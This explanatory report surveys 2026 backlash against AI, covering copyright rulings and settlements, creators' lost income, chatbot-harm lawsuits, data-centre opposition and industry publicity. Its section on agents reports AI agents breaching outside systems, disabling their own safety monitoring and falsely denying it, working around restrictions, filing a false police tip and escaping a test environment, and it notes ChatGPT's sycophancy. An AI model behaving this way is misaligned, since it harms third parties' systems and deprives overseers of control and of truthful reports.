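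Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) reports that the settlement pays about $3,000 for each of some 482,000 books, and that authors or publishers have claimed about 91% of them. The number of books covered is roughly 7% of the number of pirated files, partly because the library contained duplicates and the settlement covered only books that met certain conditions, such as registration with the US Copyright Office. Some authors objected that the sum was too small or that the settlement left out copyright owners who deserved a share. The judge overruled these objections but cut the lawyers' fees from the requested $187.5 million to about $101 million. Other authors opted out and are still suing.

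Anthropic paid for pirating books, not for training on them. Alsup had ruled that the company could lawfully buy printed books, scan them and train on the scans. At $20 a copy, the 482,000 books would have cost less than $10 million. Anthropic could have avoided the objection to theft by buying them. But an author who objects to being in the training data at all would have gained only one sale from that, and would still have to compete with the AI.

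### Whether competition counts as harm

Two days after Alsup's ruling, another federal judge in San Francisco, Vince Chhabria, decided *Kadrey v. Meta*, a similar case brought by thirteen authors. Meta also won on training, but Chhabria stressed that it had won because these authors had made the wrong arguments and offered too little evidence. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be illegal in many circumstances.

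The judges disagreed about the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Suppose a romance novelist sells 10,000 copies a year. AI-written romances then go on sale in large numbers, and her sales fall to 8,000, although none of the new books copies her text. Alsup would not have counted the 2,000 lost sales. He compared the authors' complaint to objecting that teaching children to write well may lead to competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because AI lets one person produce endless competing books with almost no effort. He called this kind of harm market dilution and thought it could defeat a claim of fair use if authors proved it.

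Alsup is a trial judge, so his ruling that training on books is fair use doesn't bind other judges, and the settlement ended the case before an appeals court could review it. Anthropic's lawyer therefore overstated the ruling's force by saying that it "remains the law today", in a statement quoted by Reuters. The US Copyright Office was less certain in a May 2025 report, concluding that some training may qualify as fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*.

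The first appeals court to consider AI training ruled against the AI company. Ross Intelligence, a start-up that has since closed, built a legal search tool using material derived from Westlaw's headnotes, which are short summaries of points of law that Thomson Reuters sells to lawyers. On 29 September 2026 the Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit held that the headnotes were protected by copyright and rejected Ross's fair use defence. Kevin Madigan, writing for the Copyright Alliance, which represents copyright owners, sees the ruling as a warning to generative AI companies facing copyright claims (*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, 2026). Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the decision, particularly its treatment of "merger", the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there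 are very few ways to express an idea.

The ruling may matter less to Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI than Madigan suggests. Kyle Jahner (2026) points out in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's software did not generate new text and competed directly with the product it had learned from. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, although lawyers expect others to test its reasoning in such cases soon.

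### The New York Times against OpenAI

The biggest undecided American case combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those brought by The New York Times and the Authors Guild. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to rule on fair use without a trial. Stein has allowed outsiders to file 56 briefs, according to *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Justin Hendrix, 2026).

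OpenAI and Microsoft argue that their models learn from works instead of reproducing them. A novelist doesn't need permission to learn from the novels she reads, and copyright protects an author's wording but not her facts, ideas or style. American courts have also allowed wholesale copying before. In 2015 an appeals court accepted Google's scanning of millions of books because people could search the books but read only snippets. In the New York Times lawsuit, the Justice Department sided with OpenAI and told the court that the public benefits of training "far outweigh any competitive harm", according to AFP's *US government sides with OpenAI in New York Times copyright lawsuit* (2026). It added that requiring payment would make it harder for new companies to enter the market and would mostly subsidise old media companies.

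Some supporters of this argument do not sell AI. In October OpenAI published excerpts from 20 filings that favoured fair use. Some came from technology lobbyists and an investment firm, and others came from librarians, law professors, the American Council of the Blind and an organisation of authors. But OpenAI chose the excerpts, and Luís Rijo (2026) notes in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that its post mentioned none of the briefs on the other side. The post also left out the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia and thinks that the training was probably fair use, but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in ChatGPT's answers probably is not.

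The publishers reply that this is unlicensed copying for products that compete with theirs. The Copyright Alliance (2026) adds that AI companies can buy permission, and lists deals between Amazon and The New York Times, OpenAI and the Associated Press, and Stability AI and two of the largest record companies. On this argument, every unlicensed use costs the owner a fee. Both Alsup and Chhabria thought this reasoning circular, because an author loses a fee only if the law entitled her to one. Still, the deals undercut the claim that asking permission is impossible, at least where a single company owns a large catalogue. Reaching millions of bloggers and amateur photographers would be much harder.

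Some of the evidence that AI products compete with publishers comes from inside OpenAI. In messages that the court unsealed, Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, wrote that publishers face an "existential threat" from AI products that are "largely substitutive". Romy Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Unsealed OpenAI emails bolster NYT copyright case*, describes the messages as new support for the Times's case. They make it harder to say that publishers have simply misunderstood the product, although Turley was giving an opinion, not measuring lost readers, and may have been thinking of chatbots that answer questions about the news rather than of training.

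### Europe

The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case on generative AI. Like Company, which runs Hungarian news sites, claims that Google trained its Gemini models on the company's articles and reproduced them in the chatbot's answers. On 3 November 2026 Maciej Szpunar, an Advocate General who advises the court, made almost the same distinction as Wikimedia. *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026) summarises his advice.

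Szpunar considers the questions about training hypothetical, because there is no evidence that Google used Like Company's articles for it. He still advises that European law generally permits training under an exception for text and data mining (the automated analysis of large collections). In the *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* itself, he accepts that training involves copying protected works, but does not think the exception harms their owners unreasonably. Owners can opt out of the exception, but companies do not have to ask them first.

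Szpunar takes a different view of a chatbot's answers. A publisher owns the wording of its articles but not the news in them, so Google might infringe its rights if Gemini got around a paywall to reach an article, or if an answer reused so much of the article's recognisable wording that the reader no longer needed the original. The company would be responsible if such copying was inherent in its business or if it had not taken credible steps to prevent it. The judges don't have to follow this advice and have yet to rule.

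Trial courts in Europe have disagreed about whether a trained model is itself a copy. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music-rights society, after finding that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics of nine songs. A week earlier the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image generator was not an infringing copy of Getty Images' photographs, because the model did not store them. Getty had already dropped its main claim about training because it lacked evidence that the training had happened in Britain.

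None of these rulings would settle the wider dispute about the backlash. The courts have not held that all AI training is illegal, and a better explanation of the law might correct someone who believes it is. But she would still believe, correctly, that companies used people's work without asking.

### Lost commissions and lower pay

Creators' own reports suggest that AI is already costing some of them money. The Society of Authors in Britain surveyed about 800 of its members in January 2024, and 26% of illustrators and 36% of translators said they had lost work to generative AI. In a University of Cambridge survey of 258 British novelists, which Clementine Collett published in November 2025, 39% said AI had already reduced their income and 85% expected it to in future. Many novelists also earn money from copywriting or translation, so a fall in income doesn't necessarily mean that readers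 are choosing AI novels.

These surveys have two weaknesses. People who have lost work are more likely to answer a survey about losing work, and illustrators can rarely know why a client stopped hiring them. The client may have used an AI image generator, hired someone cheaper or run out of money.

Xiang Hui, Oren Reshef and Luofeng Zhou studied records from Upwork, a website where freelancers find work, rather than relying on such guesses. They compared freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected strongly, such as writing and editing, with other freelancers before and after its release. Relative to the others, the affected freelancers got about 2% fewer jobs a month and earned about 5% less. Highly rated freelancers were also affected.

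A 5% loss is noticeable but far from ruinous. The study covers only small commissions, not novels or albums, and only the first months after ChatGPT's launch, when the software was much worse than it is now. The economic complaint is therefore well supported for some commercial writing, but a large effect on authors' book sales has yet to be shown. Winning in court would help only partly. The settlement with Anthropic pays once for each book, often with a share for the publisher, and a copywriter whose clients have left may not own a registered book.

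### Consent and payment

Much of the public agrees with creators that AI companies should need permission to train on their work. Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries in 2025 for the French music-streaming service Deezer. 65% thought companies should not be allowed to train AI on copyrighted material, and 70% thought fully AI-generated music threatens musicians' livelihoods. Deezer promotes its efforts to detect AI music, so it had an interest in the result. The question about training also didn't mention what people might lose under a ban, such as better or cheaper AI.

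People may agree with this complaint but oppose AI for other reasons. When Morning Consult let Americans pick from 16 criticisms of AI companies, 32% chose training on data without clear consent, about half the share in the Deezer survey. Copying was also not among the most common worries when Slingshot's respondents answered in their own words. The issue seems to matter intensely to people who make things for a living and moderately to everyone else.

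Majority opinion doesn't settle whether the companies owed creators a choice. The best argument against requiring consent is that culture has always grown by people learning from one another's work without asking. The best reply is that a human reader learns slowly, usually from copies somebody paid for, and becomes one more writer, while a company that copies millions of books can sell a substitute for their authors' labour to everyone at once. Graham James, a spokesman for The New York Times, argued in a statement that taking work without permission or compensation would undermine the human-made work on which AI depends. The argument is self-interested, since the newspaper is seeking damages, but its motives don't affect whether AI depends on human-made work.

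### Turning on other users of AI

The criticism of Hank Green, a popular science presenter on YouTube, suggests that people don't object to AI mainly because of Altman or Musk. If they did, they should be more forgiving when somebody they have liked for years uses it. After Green posted a video on 29 July 2026, viewers picked out phrases that they associated with ChatGPT and accused him of having AI write his script. He denied it, but admitted that he had come to rely on AI too much for research, and later published rules limiting his use of it (the episode appears in Axios' *The AI perception bubble*).

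Brands have also been criticised for using AI in advertisements. In December 2025 the fashion house Valentino posted a video in which models emerged from handbags and human arms twisted into its logo. It labelled the video as AI-generated, and viewers called it cheap and unsettling. McDonald's in the Netherlands released an AI-made Christmas advertisement full of burnt food and family mishaps, which viewers found sloppy and emotionally empty. McGraw Hill, the textbook publisher, reports that both companies withdrew their advertisements, and that telling viewers about the people who had worked on them changed few minds.

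People may react this way for at least three reasons: they dislike what AI produces, they want a human being to have made the work, or the work reminds them of AI companies they distrust. Complaints about the two advertisements mostly concerned how they looked. In a Gartner survey that Axios cites, 57% of Generation Z and millennials said generative AI had made content worse. But a viewer who knows that a luxury brand used AI may notice poor quality that she would otherwise have missed. Nobody counts the AI-made advertisements that draw no complaints, so the famous failures are weak evidence of how viewers respond to a typical one.

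Green's case is more telling because, if he wrote the script himself, as he says, his viewers were angry about the suspected use of AI rather than anything AI had produced. The readers who turned against *Shy Girl* may also have been reacting to suspicion, though some thought the book was bad too.

### The same work with a different label

Experiments can hold the work constant and change only its label. In 2023, Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues at Duke University showed people AI-generated pictures, some of them labelled as human-made. People preferred the pictures with the human label and thought they were worth more money. AI's visible flaws can't explain this, because all the pictures were AI-generated. The label's effect on how much people liked a picture and how beautiful they found it also varied with how much effort and how much of a story they saw in it, which suggests that they valued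 the idea that a person had worked on it.

In a 2024 study, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery mixed poems by poets such as Shakespeare and Sylvia Plath with ChatGPT imitations, and asked people without special knowledge of poetry to tell them apart. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance. In a second experiment, people rated the AI poems higher on qualities such as rhythm and beauty, possibly because they were simpler. Telling people that AI had written a poem lowered their ratings, whoever had really written it, so they disliked the idea of AI authorship rather than the poems themselves.

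That leaves the wish for a human maker and the association with AI companies. A 2009 experiment by Ulrich Kirk and colleagues helps to separate them. The researchers showed people abstract images, describing some as works from an art gallery and others as computer-generated, and people preferred the supposed gallery works. OpenAI was founded six years later, so the participants could not have been reacting to its chief executive. The experiment was small, and a gallery label suggests expert approval as well as a human maker. Even so, it shows that people can rate a computer's work lower without having any AI company to resent.

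Resentment may since have added to the effect of labelling a picture as AI-made. Bellaiche and colleagues found that the label had less effect on people with a more positive attitude to AI when they judged how profound a picture was and what it was worth. Those attitudes could come from views about jobs, copied work or particular executives, and the experiment doesn't show which. Researchers could learn more by attributing the same picture to an OpenAI product, a university's free program, or a program trained only on art whose makers had agreed and been paid. A difference between the first two would suggest that the company affects viewers' judgments, and a better rating for the third would mean that the way companies obtained their training art does too.

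Distrust of a company clearly mattered in one case that Axios describes. OpenAI invited online creators to a luxury "Summer Club" in New York's Hudson Valley, and their followers criticised them for promoting it, citing jobs, the environment and corporate power. Those creators were advertising OpenAI, whereas Green was only making a video. His viewers wanted him to have written it himself, and a more popular OpenAI would not have satisfied them.

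## Harm from chatbots, software agents and data centres

Some of the harm that people blame on AI has certainly happened. OpenAI's software agents have broken into other organisations' computer systems, and data centres have raised wholesale electricity prices across much of the eastern United States. Families and state governments also allege that chatbots have contributed to suicides and violence, but nobody has established how often these would not have happened without a chatbot.

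### The lawsuits against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of eight American states sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. They allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to hurt themselves or others, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They also say OpenAI made the chatbot agreeable to win users' trust and misled the public about how safe it was. They are suing under consumer protection laws, so they generally have to show that the company deceived people, not that ChatGPT caused a particular death. They want penalties and changes to the product. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some also want the courts to restrict work on self-improving models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human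 values.

Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, although Republican voters have become less worried about AI than Democrats. Newsroom America's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that Florida had sued in June and the Canadian province of British Columbia in September. Officials object to other companies too. Kentucky brought the first state case over a chatbot, suing Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters (Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026)). In a letter, 42 attorneys general also demanded stronger safeguards from Google, Meta, Anthropic and several others, according to ConsumerAffairs' *Attorneys general press AI companies over chatbot safety lapses*.

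Plaintiffs in dozens of private lawsuits make more specific claims. Seven suits filed in California in November 2025, on behalf of six adults and a teenager, allege that ChatGPT caused suicides and delusions, including in people with no earlier mental illness (Fortune (2025)). A 49-year-old Pennsylvania woman says that long conversations with ChatGPT left her with severe psychiatric problems (NJBIZ's *Former AG Platkin sues OpenAI over ChatGPT mental harms*). Relatives of people killed in a mass shooting in Canada have also sued. The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, who killed himself in 2025 at age 16. According to Radio Royal, Florida's complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him it would not try to talk him out of his feelings, and that it helped him plan his death.

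OpenAI responds that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break, and that no system can be perfect. In August 2026 it introduced a version of ChatGPT for teenagers with stronger protections around suicide and sexual conversations. Fortune points out that the states' allegations may all concern earlier events. But Common Sense Media, a group that reviews technology for families, tested the new version and found that some protections did not work as intended.

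OpenAI's own account supports one part of the complaint. In April 2025 the company acknowledged that GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, was too ready to agree with users and flatter them, a fault known as sycophancy. The Florida complaint also cites a Washington Post analysis of 47,000 conversations, in which ChatGPT told users "yes" about ten times as often as "no" (PPC Land). Users had chosen to share these conversations, so they may not be typical, and most questions that get a "yes" are harmless. Still, a chatbot that agrees too readily is a danger to someone who is losing touch with reality.

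### How common serious harm is

A lawsuit describes one terrible case in detail, and even a hundred such cases would not show how often they occur among hundreds of millions of users. The best-known figures come from OpenAI itself. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), the company estimated that 0.15% of users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. About 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first figure comes to:

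0.0015 × 800,000,000 = 1,200,000 people a week

Most of these people were probably in distress before they opened ChatGPT. About one American adult in twenty has serious thoughts of suicide each year, so any product with this many users will have some who are suicidal. To measure how much harm ChatGPT does, researchers would need to know how many people it made worse and how many it led to seek help.

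OpenAI also tested its models on deliberately difficult conversations about self-harm. An updated model met the company's own standard 91% of the time, up from 77% for the previous version. The 9% failure rate should not be applied to all 1.2 million people, because the test conversations were harder than ordinary ones. OpenAI has since replaced these models.

Research hasn't settled whether chatbots cause such harm. Cathy Fang and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI (2025) had 981 people use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigned to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. Those who used it more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, whichever version they were assigned. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have talked to it more. The study was also too small and short to detect an outcome as rare as suicide.

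In Annenberg's summer survey, 61% of Americans expected AI to harm children's safety online. This worry is reasonable if it means that chatbots endanger some vulnerable teenagers and companies have been slow to protect them. The evidence doesn't show that a typical teenager who uses ChatGPT is likely to be seriously harmed. But parents can worry about harm they think is unlikely, and many would not accept a small risk of this kind from any other product.

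### Agents that broke into real systems

AI agents can visit websites and run programs by themselves, so their mistakes can affect other people's computer systems. By mid-October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). In the most notorious case, which became public in July, an agent hacked into another AI company. OpenAI says its review of other incidents has found nothing nearly as serious.

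In June an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government didn't learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". On 20 October OpenAI described two more cases, in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI said this might be a "benign" excess of persistence but admitted that it had no satisfying explanation.

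Anthropic reported similar trouble in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some belonging to American government agencies. In most cases, it worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website, which marked it as spam. Anthropic called the overall impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

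The companies whose products were at fault reported these incidents, so there is little doubt that they happened. The direct damage appears to have been small. The implications for the future are much less certain. Nothing that an agent did in Australia or Philadelphia comes close to proving the "plausible threat of civilizational collapse" that Idaho alleges in its lawsuit against OpenAI. The incidents do show that two leading companies could not reliably keep their agents within the limits they had set. More capable agents that behaved the same way could do much more damage.

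Public fear of AI doesn't seem to come from these events. Few people in Engagious's focus groups had heard of the OpenAI agent that escaped its test environment, and most Americans were already mainly concerned about AI in 2023, when chatbots could do little except write. The incidents are some evidence for the common fear that AI might threaten human survival, but far better evidence for the narrower worry that companies are releasing agents they can't fully control.

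### Whether the warnings are only marketing

Altman has called Amodei's warnings "fear-based marketing", and Krugman suspects that both men frightened the public to impress investors. A chief executive who says that his product might be dangerous also implies that it is powerful. But the incidents don't fit this theory well, because a company that wanted to advertise its agents' frightening abilities probably wouldn't have waited months to tell the Australian government, or chosen a spam message to the Philadelphia police as an example.

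Many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released, according to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (2026). Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and have found them hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, and others want training to stop. They are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, and that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe.

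"Many" could mean almost any number, and the warnings may be mistaken or exaggerated. But they are hard to explain as advertising, because the employees giving them want their employer to sell less. Employees who own shares do gain if investors think the company's unreleased models are astonishing. However, a model earns nothing from customers until it is released, and a company about to sell shares to the public has good reason not to want its staff saying that training should stop.

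A warning can also be both sincere and useful for sales, so even if one executive exaggerated, the danger could still be real. The wider dispute depends on whether honest spokesmen would have had to mention the danger, and after the incidents of 2026 they would have. Some of the alarm about AI agents would therefore have arisen however well the companies had presented themselves.

### Opposition to data centres

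Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) reports that 61% of Americans opposed building new data centres in their area and only 14% were in favour. Majorities of both parties opposed them. Gallup (2026) found 71% opposed in March, compared with 53% for a nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked about them in 2001. ITIF's *Data Centers Are Americans’ Least Favored Form of Development* (2026) describes an August poll by the polling firm Public First in which only 46% opposed a data centre, though that was still the worst result of ten kinds of building. After the November elections, Rasmussen Reports' *57% Would Oppose Local Data Center Construction* put opposition at 57%.

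Specific complaints have also grown. *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (Kennedy, 2026) reports the share of adults who told Pew that data centres are "mostly bad" for each of five things.

| Mostly bad for (%) | January 2026 | August 2026 | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours' quality of life | 30 | 49 | 19 |
| The environment | 39 | 54 | 15 |
| Household energy bills | 38 | 50 | 12 |
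| Jobs in the area | 15 | 24 | 9 |
| Local tax income | 12 | 21 | 9 |

Supporters of data centres find the hostility towards the facilities baffling. *Panic! At the Data Center*, an opinion article in the *Washington Examiner*, attributes it mostly to "misinformation and social panic". The article points out that Loudoun County, Virginia, has had more data centres than anywhere else for years and is one of the richest counties in the United States. Whether the article's explanation is fair depends on the complaint.

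### Electricity bills

The complaint about electricity is well founded in the region served by PJM, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states from Illinois to New Jersey. PJM holds auctions in which it pays power plants in advance to be available when demand is highest. If it expects many new data centres, it has to secure more power this way, and the price rises for every customer, even before the data centres open.

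Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that watches PJM's markets for abuse, has calculated what this costs. Data centres added $11.11 to each megawatt-hour of wholesale power in the first half of 2026, or 9.7% of the total price, according to Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026). A megawatt-hour is 1,000 kilowatt-hours. The average home in Pennsylvania used 817 kilowatt-hours a month in 2024 and paid $145.17 for them, as EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill*, a table of American government figures, records. If suppliers passed the whole cost on evenly, that home would pay an extra:

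0.817 × $11.11 ≈ $9.08 a month

That is about $109 a year, or 6% of the 2024 bill. Data centres have made electricity more expensive for Pennsylvanians, but they are not to blame for the whole increase. The wholesale cost of power in PJM rose by $38.34 per megawatt-hour in a year, and this charge accounts for at most 29% of the rise. Most of the rise came from the price of the electricity itself, which was extraordinarily high in January.

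The $9 leaves out some costs, since the monitor's figure doesn't include any effect data centres have had on the price of energy or transmission (Utility Dive, 2026). Lapp (2026), who represents Maryland's electricity customers, complains that they are paying for power lines that serve data centres in other states. The effect on capacity prices is also growing. In the auction for 2028–29, data centres accounted for $6.3 billion of the $16.4 billion in charges.

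EPRI (2026), a research institute funded by electricity companies, estimated that data centres modestly lowered average retail electricity prices in the United States between 2015 and 2024. A grid has large fixed costs, and a big new customer can spread them over more sales. Companies might have built where power was already cheap, so EPRI used a statistical method meant to remove the effect of that choice. A review by the consultancy E3, *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026), describes the evidence as mixed. It cites a Georgia Tech working paper that found prices rose slightly on average after a county's first data centre arrived.

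EPRI's results, which rest on data that end in 2024, may not hold for long. Data centres' share of American electricity use could grow from about 4.5% now to between 9.5% and 15% by 2030, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026). New demand lowers prices only while the grid has spare capacity. The complaint is therefore exaggerated as a claim about the whole country over the past decade, but quite reasonable as a forecast.

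### Water, noise and jobs

Opponents of data centres talk about water more than anything else. When the University of Virginia's National Security Institute asked 3,200 adults to explain their views, opponents' most common words were "water", "resources" and "environment" (*Data Center Opinion Project*, 2026). American data centres used an estimated 17 billion gallons of water in 2023, three times as much as in 2014 (Fortune, 2026). That is about 47 million gallons a day, equivalent to roughly 0.1% of the 39 billion gallons a day that public water systems supplied in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey. Power plants use far more water to generate the data centres' electricity, though often in other places.

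Low water use nationally doesn't help a town that is short of water. In The Dalles, a small city in Oregon, Google's data centres used more than a quarter of the city's water in 2021. Some cooling systems, however, recirculate their water and need very little. *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024), a study by the state legislature's audit commission, found that most sites used no more water than a large office building, although a few used much more. The complaint about water use is therefore exaggerated for the country as a whole and for most sites in Virginia, but true in some places. According to Caltech, Amazon abandoned a project in Tucson, in the Arizona desert, because of local concern about its cooling system.

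Fewer figures exist for noise. The fans that cool a data centre run day and night, and *AI's Physical Footprint*, a brief from the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, says that their constant low hum disturbs neighbours and creates health risks. The Virginia commission, which had no such political position, also treated noise as a real problem for some residents. It found that about a third of the state's data centres are near residential areas, and recommended that local governments be allowed to require a noise study before approving a project. Noise is a valid complaint from people who live next to a badly sited data centre, but it hardly matters to anyone else.

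The public may have overestimated the permanent work that data centres provide. Salata Institute's *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices* (2026) reports that in November 2025 nearly two-thirds of Americans thought a data centre would create long-term jobs. The Virginia commission found that building a typical data centre could employ about 1,500 people at the busiest point, but running it took only about 50. *The Infrastructure Divide* (2026) finds in earlier research on local opposition that residents doubt a project will bring much permanent work, and such doubts are usually right. There is less evidence that a data centre will destroy local jobs, unless that means the jobs that the AI inside it may replace.

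### Whether data centres stand in for AI

Some of the opposition to data centres may be about AI itself. A data centre has a physical location and needs a permit, so people angry about AI can go to a meeting and try to stop it. In a survey by the advisory firm Milltown Partners, only 8% of the people who opposed data centres lived near one (Fortune (2026)). That figure alone doesn't rule out noise or traffic as reasons for opposition, because we also need to know how many Americans live near a data centre. If 8% of supporters do too, living near one makes no difference to people's views.

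Researchers have tried to separate the two motives by changing what the building is for. Public First asked whether America should build more data centres for various purposes. For online banking, video streaming and photo storage, 42% were in favour and 24% against. For training AI models, 31% were in favour and 33% against. By this measure, about 27% of the opposition to AI data centres depends on the AI:

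(33 − 24) / 33 ≈ 27%

The calculation is rough. The question was about America in general, so respondents didn't have to imagine the noise, and people may reasonably expect an AI data centre to be bigger and use more power than one that stores photographs. ITIF, the think tank that co-sponsored the poll, also wants more data centres built.

The National Security Institute's *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026) draws a stronger conclusion from a randomised experiment that compared people's reactions to data centres, warehouses, nuclear power plants and landfills. People seemed to weigh the advantages and drawbacks of the other three, but the report concludes that their reactions to data centres were judgements of the AI industry. However, a landfill differs from a data centre in smell, size and much else. A more revealing experiment would describe the same building to everyone and vary only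 whether its owner was OpenAI, a bank or the local university.

The Salata Institute at Harvard reached nearly the opposite conclusion from its November 2025 survey of 1,000 people. It found that people judged data centres much as they judged other big projects, and that the expected effect on quality of life was almost three times as important as any other factor. But "quality of life" is so broad that someone who dislikes AI might give it as a reason without having any particular nuisance in mind. Opposition has also risen sharply since the survey, when data centres scored 0.51 on a scale from 0 (strong opposition) to 1 (strong support).

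Annenberg's results are the best evidence against the idea that people oppose data centres as a substitute for opposing AI. Heavy users of AI are far less negative than non-users about its effect on the country, yet 60% of them oppose a local data centre, almost the same as the 64% of non-users who do. If dislike of AI were the main reason for opposing data centres, the gap should be much wider. Opposition also rose by 12 points in four months while opinions of AI hardly moved. But opposition was highest among adults under 30, at 70%, and there is no obvious reason why noise or water use would bother them more than it bothers older adults. Young adults are also the group whose opinion of AI has worsened most.

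When people explain in their own words why they oppose data centres, they mostly give local reasons. The Washington Times (2026) reports that half of the opponents in Gallup's survey mentioned local resources, and only 14% mentioned a negative view of AI. Far more people select AI when a pollster lists it as an option. In Verasight's *What Americans weigh when a data center comes to town* (2026), 59% said they would think about higher energy or water prices if someone proposed a data centre nearby, and 44% said they would think about AI taking jobs. Most non-supporters in the National Security Institute's survey named a price for their support, with a median of $10,000, which suggests that few of them object to data centres on principle.

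Anger at AI increases opposition to data centres, perhaps by a quarter, and explains why they are less popular than warehouses, but most of the opposition has other causes. Even the opposition that is about AI isn't necessarily a reputational problem, since someone who fights a data centre because she expects AI to take her job is objecting to an effect of the technology.

### Late disclosure

A company can turn a small harm into a lasting grievance by keeping quiet about it. The Medicare breach did little direct damage, but Australians were angry partly because OpenAI's agent had carried it out in June and their government did not hear about it until September. Philadelphia's police objected less to the false tip than to the two months it took them to learn its source, a delay they called "unacceptable". American officials similarly complained that Anthropic had been "hiding the ball".

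Companies can have good reasons to wait before disclosing an incident, since they need to find out what happened. But the people whose systems an agent has entered may need to protect themselves before the investigation ends. Silence also makes a company's next assurance harder to believe, because outsiders cannot tell whether it has had no more incidents or has just not disclosed them.

The lawsuits over chatbots make a graver accusation of the same kind. Florida alleges that OpenAI concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings while marketing ChatGPT to children (Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). If the state proves this, parents will have a reason to distrust OpenAI however well the new protections for teenagers work. Some of their distrust will have been undeserved if the state fails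 to prove it.

The city of The Dalles went to court to keep Google's water use secret, arguing that it was a trade secret, and released the figures only in 2022 after a long dispute with The Oregonian. Residents who imagined the worst in the meantime weren't irrational, since the people who knew the truth had refused to tell them. Voters elsewhere also seem to distrust companies' promises. When the Rainey Center told them that technology companies had pledged to supply their own electricity so that residents' bills would not rise, 56% supported the pledge, but 61% wanted Congress to make it law and only 15% thought a voluntary commitment was enough.

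Distrust of this sort damages a company's reputation, but not in a way that supports Schmidt and Altman's view. A more likeable spokesman would not have reduced Australia's anger at being told about the breach in September, but telling Australia in June might have avoided much of it, even if the spokesman was unpopular.

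## What publicity campaigns have achieved, for AI and for earlier technologies

The AI industry spent heavily on its image in 2026, but that October more Americans still thought AI was bad for society than thought it was good. The companies seem to have published no measurements of their campaigns' effects, so it is hard to tell whether any particular campaign helped. Promoters of nuclear power and genetically modified (GM) food also tried to win the public over, and their campaigns have a much longer record.

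### What the industry tried in 2026

| Date | Effort | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| February | Advertisements by Anthropic, OpenAI and others during the Super Bowl, the American football final | Millions of dollars for Anthropic's |
| April | OpenAI's purchase of the talk show TBPN | Low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| By May | Payments to influencers for videos about competition with China | $5,000 a video |
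| May | Softer job forecasts from Altman and Amodei | Nothing |
| July | Commercials by Meta and Anthropic | Not public |
| Early August | OpenAI's retreat for influencers | $10,000 a guest, by one outsider's estimate |
| From about 31 August | Advertisements for data centres in Ohio, Wisconsin and Kansas | "Millions of dollars" |
| Until 3 November | Election spending by two networks of political groups | $79 million |

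Some of this publicity was unlikely to make AI more popular. The Next Web's *Anthropic spent millions on Super Bowl ads to roast OpenAI* describes commercials that mocked the idea of ads in chatbots, which OpenAI was planning to introduce. An OpenAI employee complained that Anthropic had a negative view of AI, in contrast to his own company's positive one (Fortune, 2026). Warning viewers about a rival's chatbot may sell Claude while making AI in general look worse.

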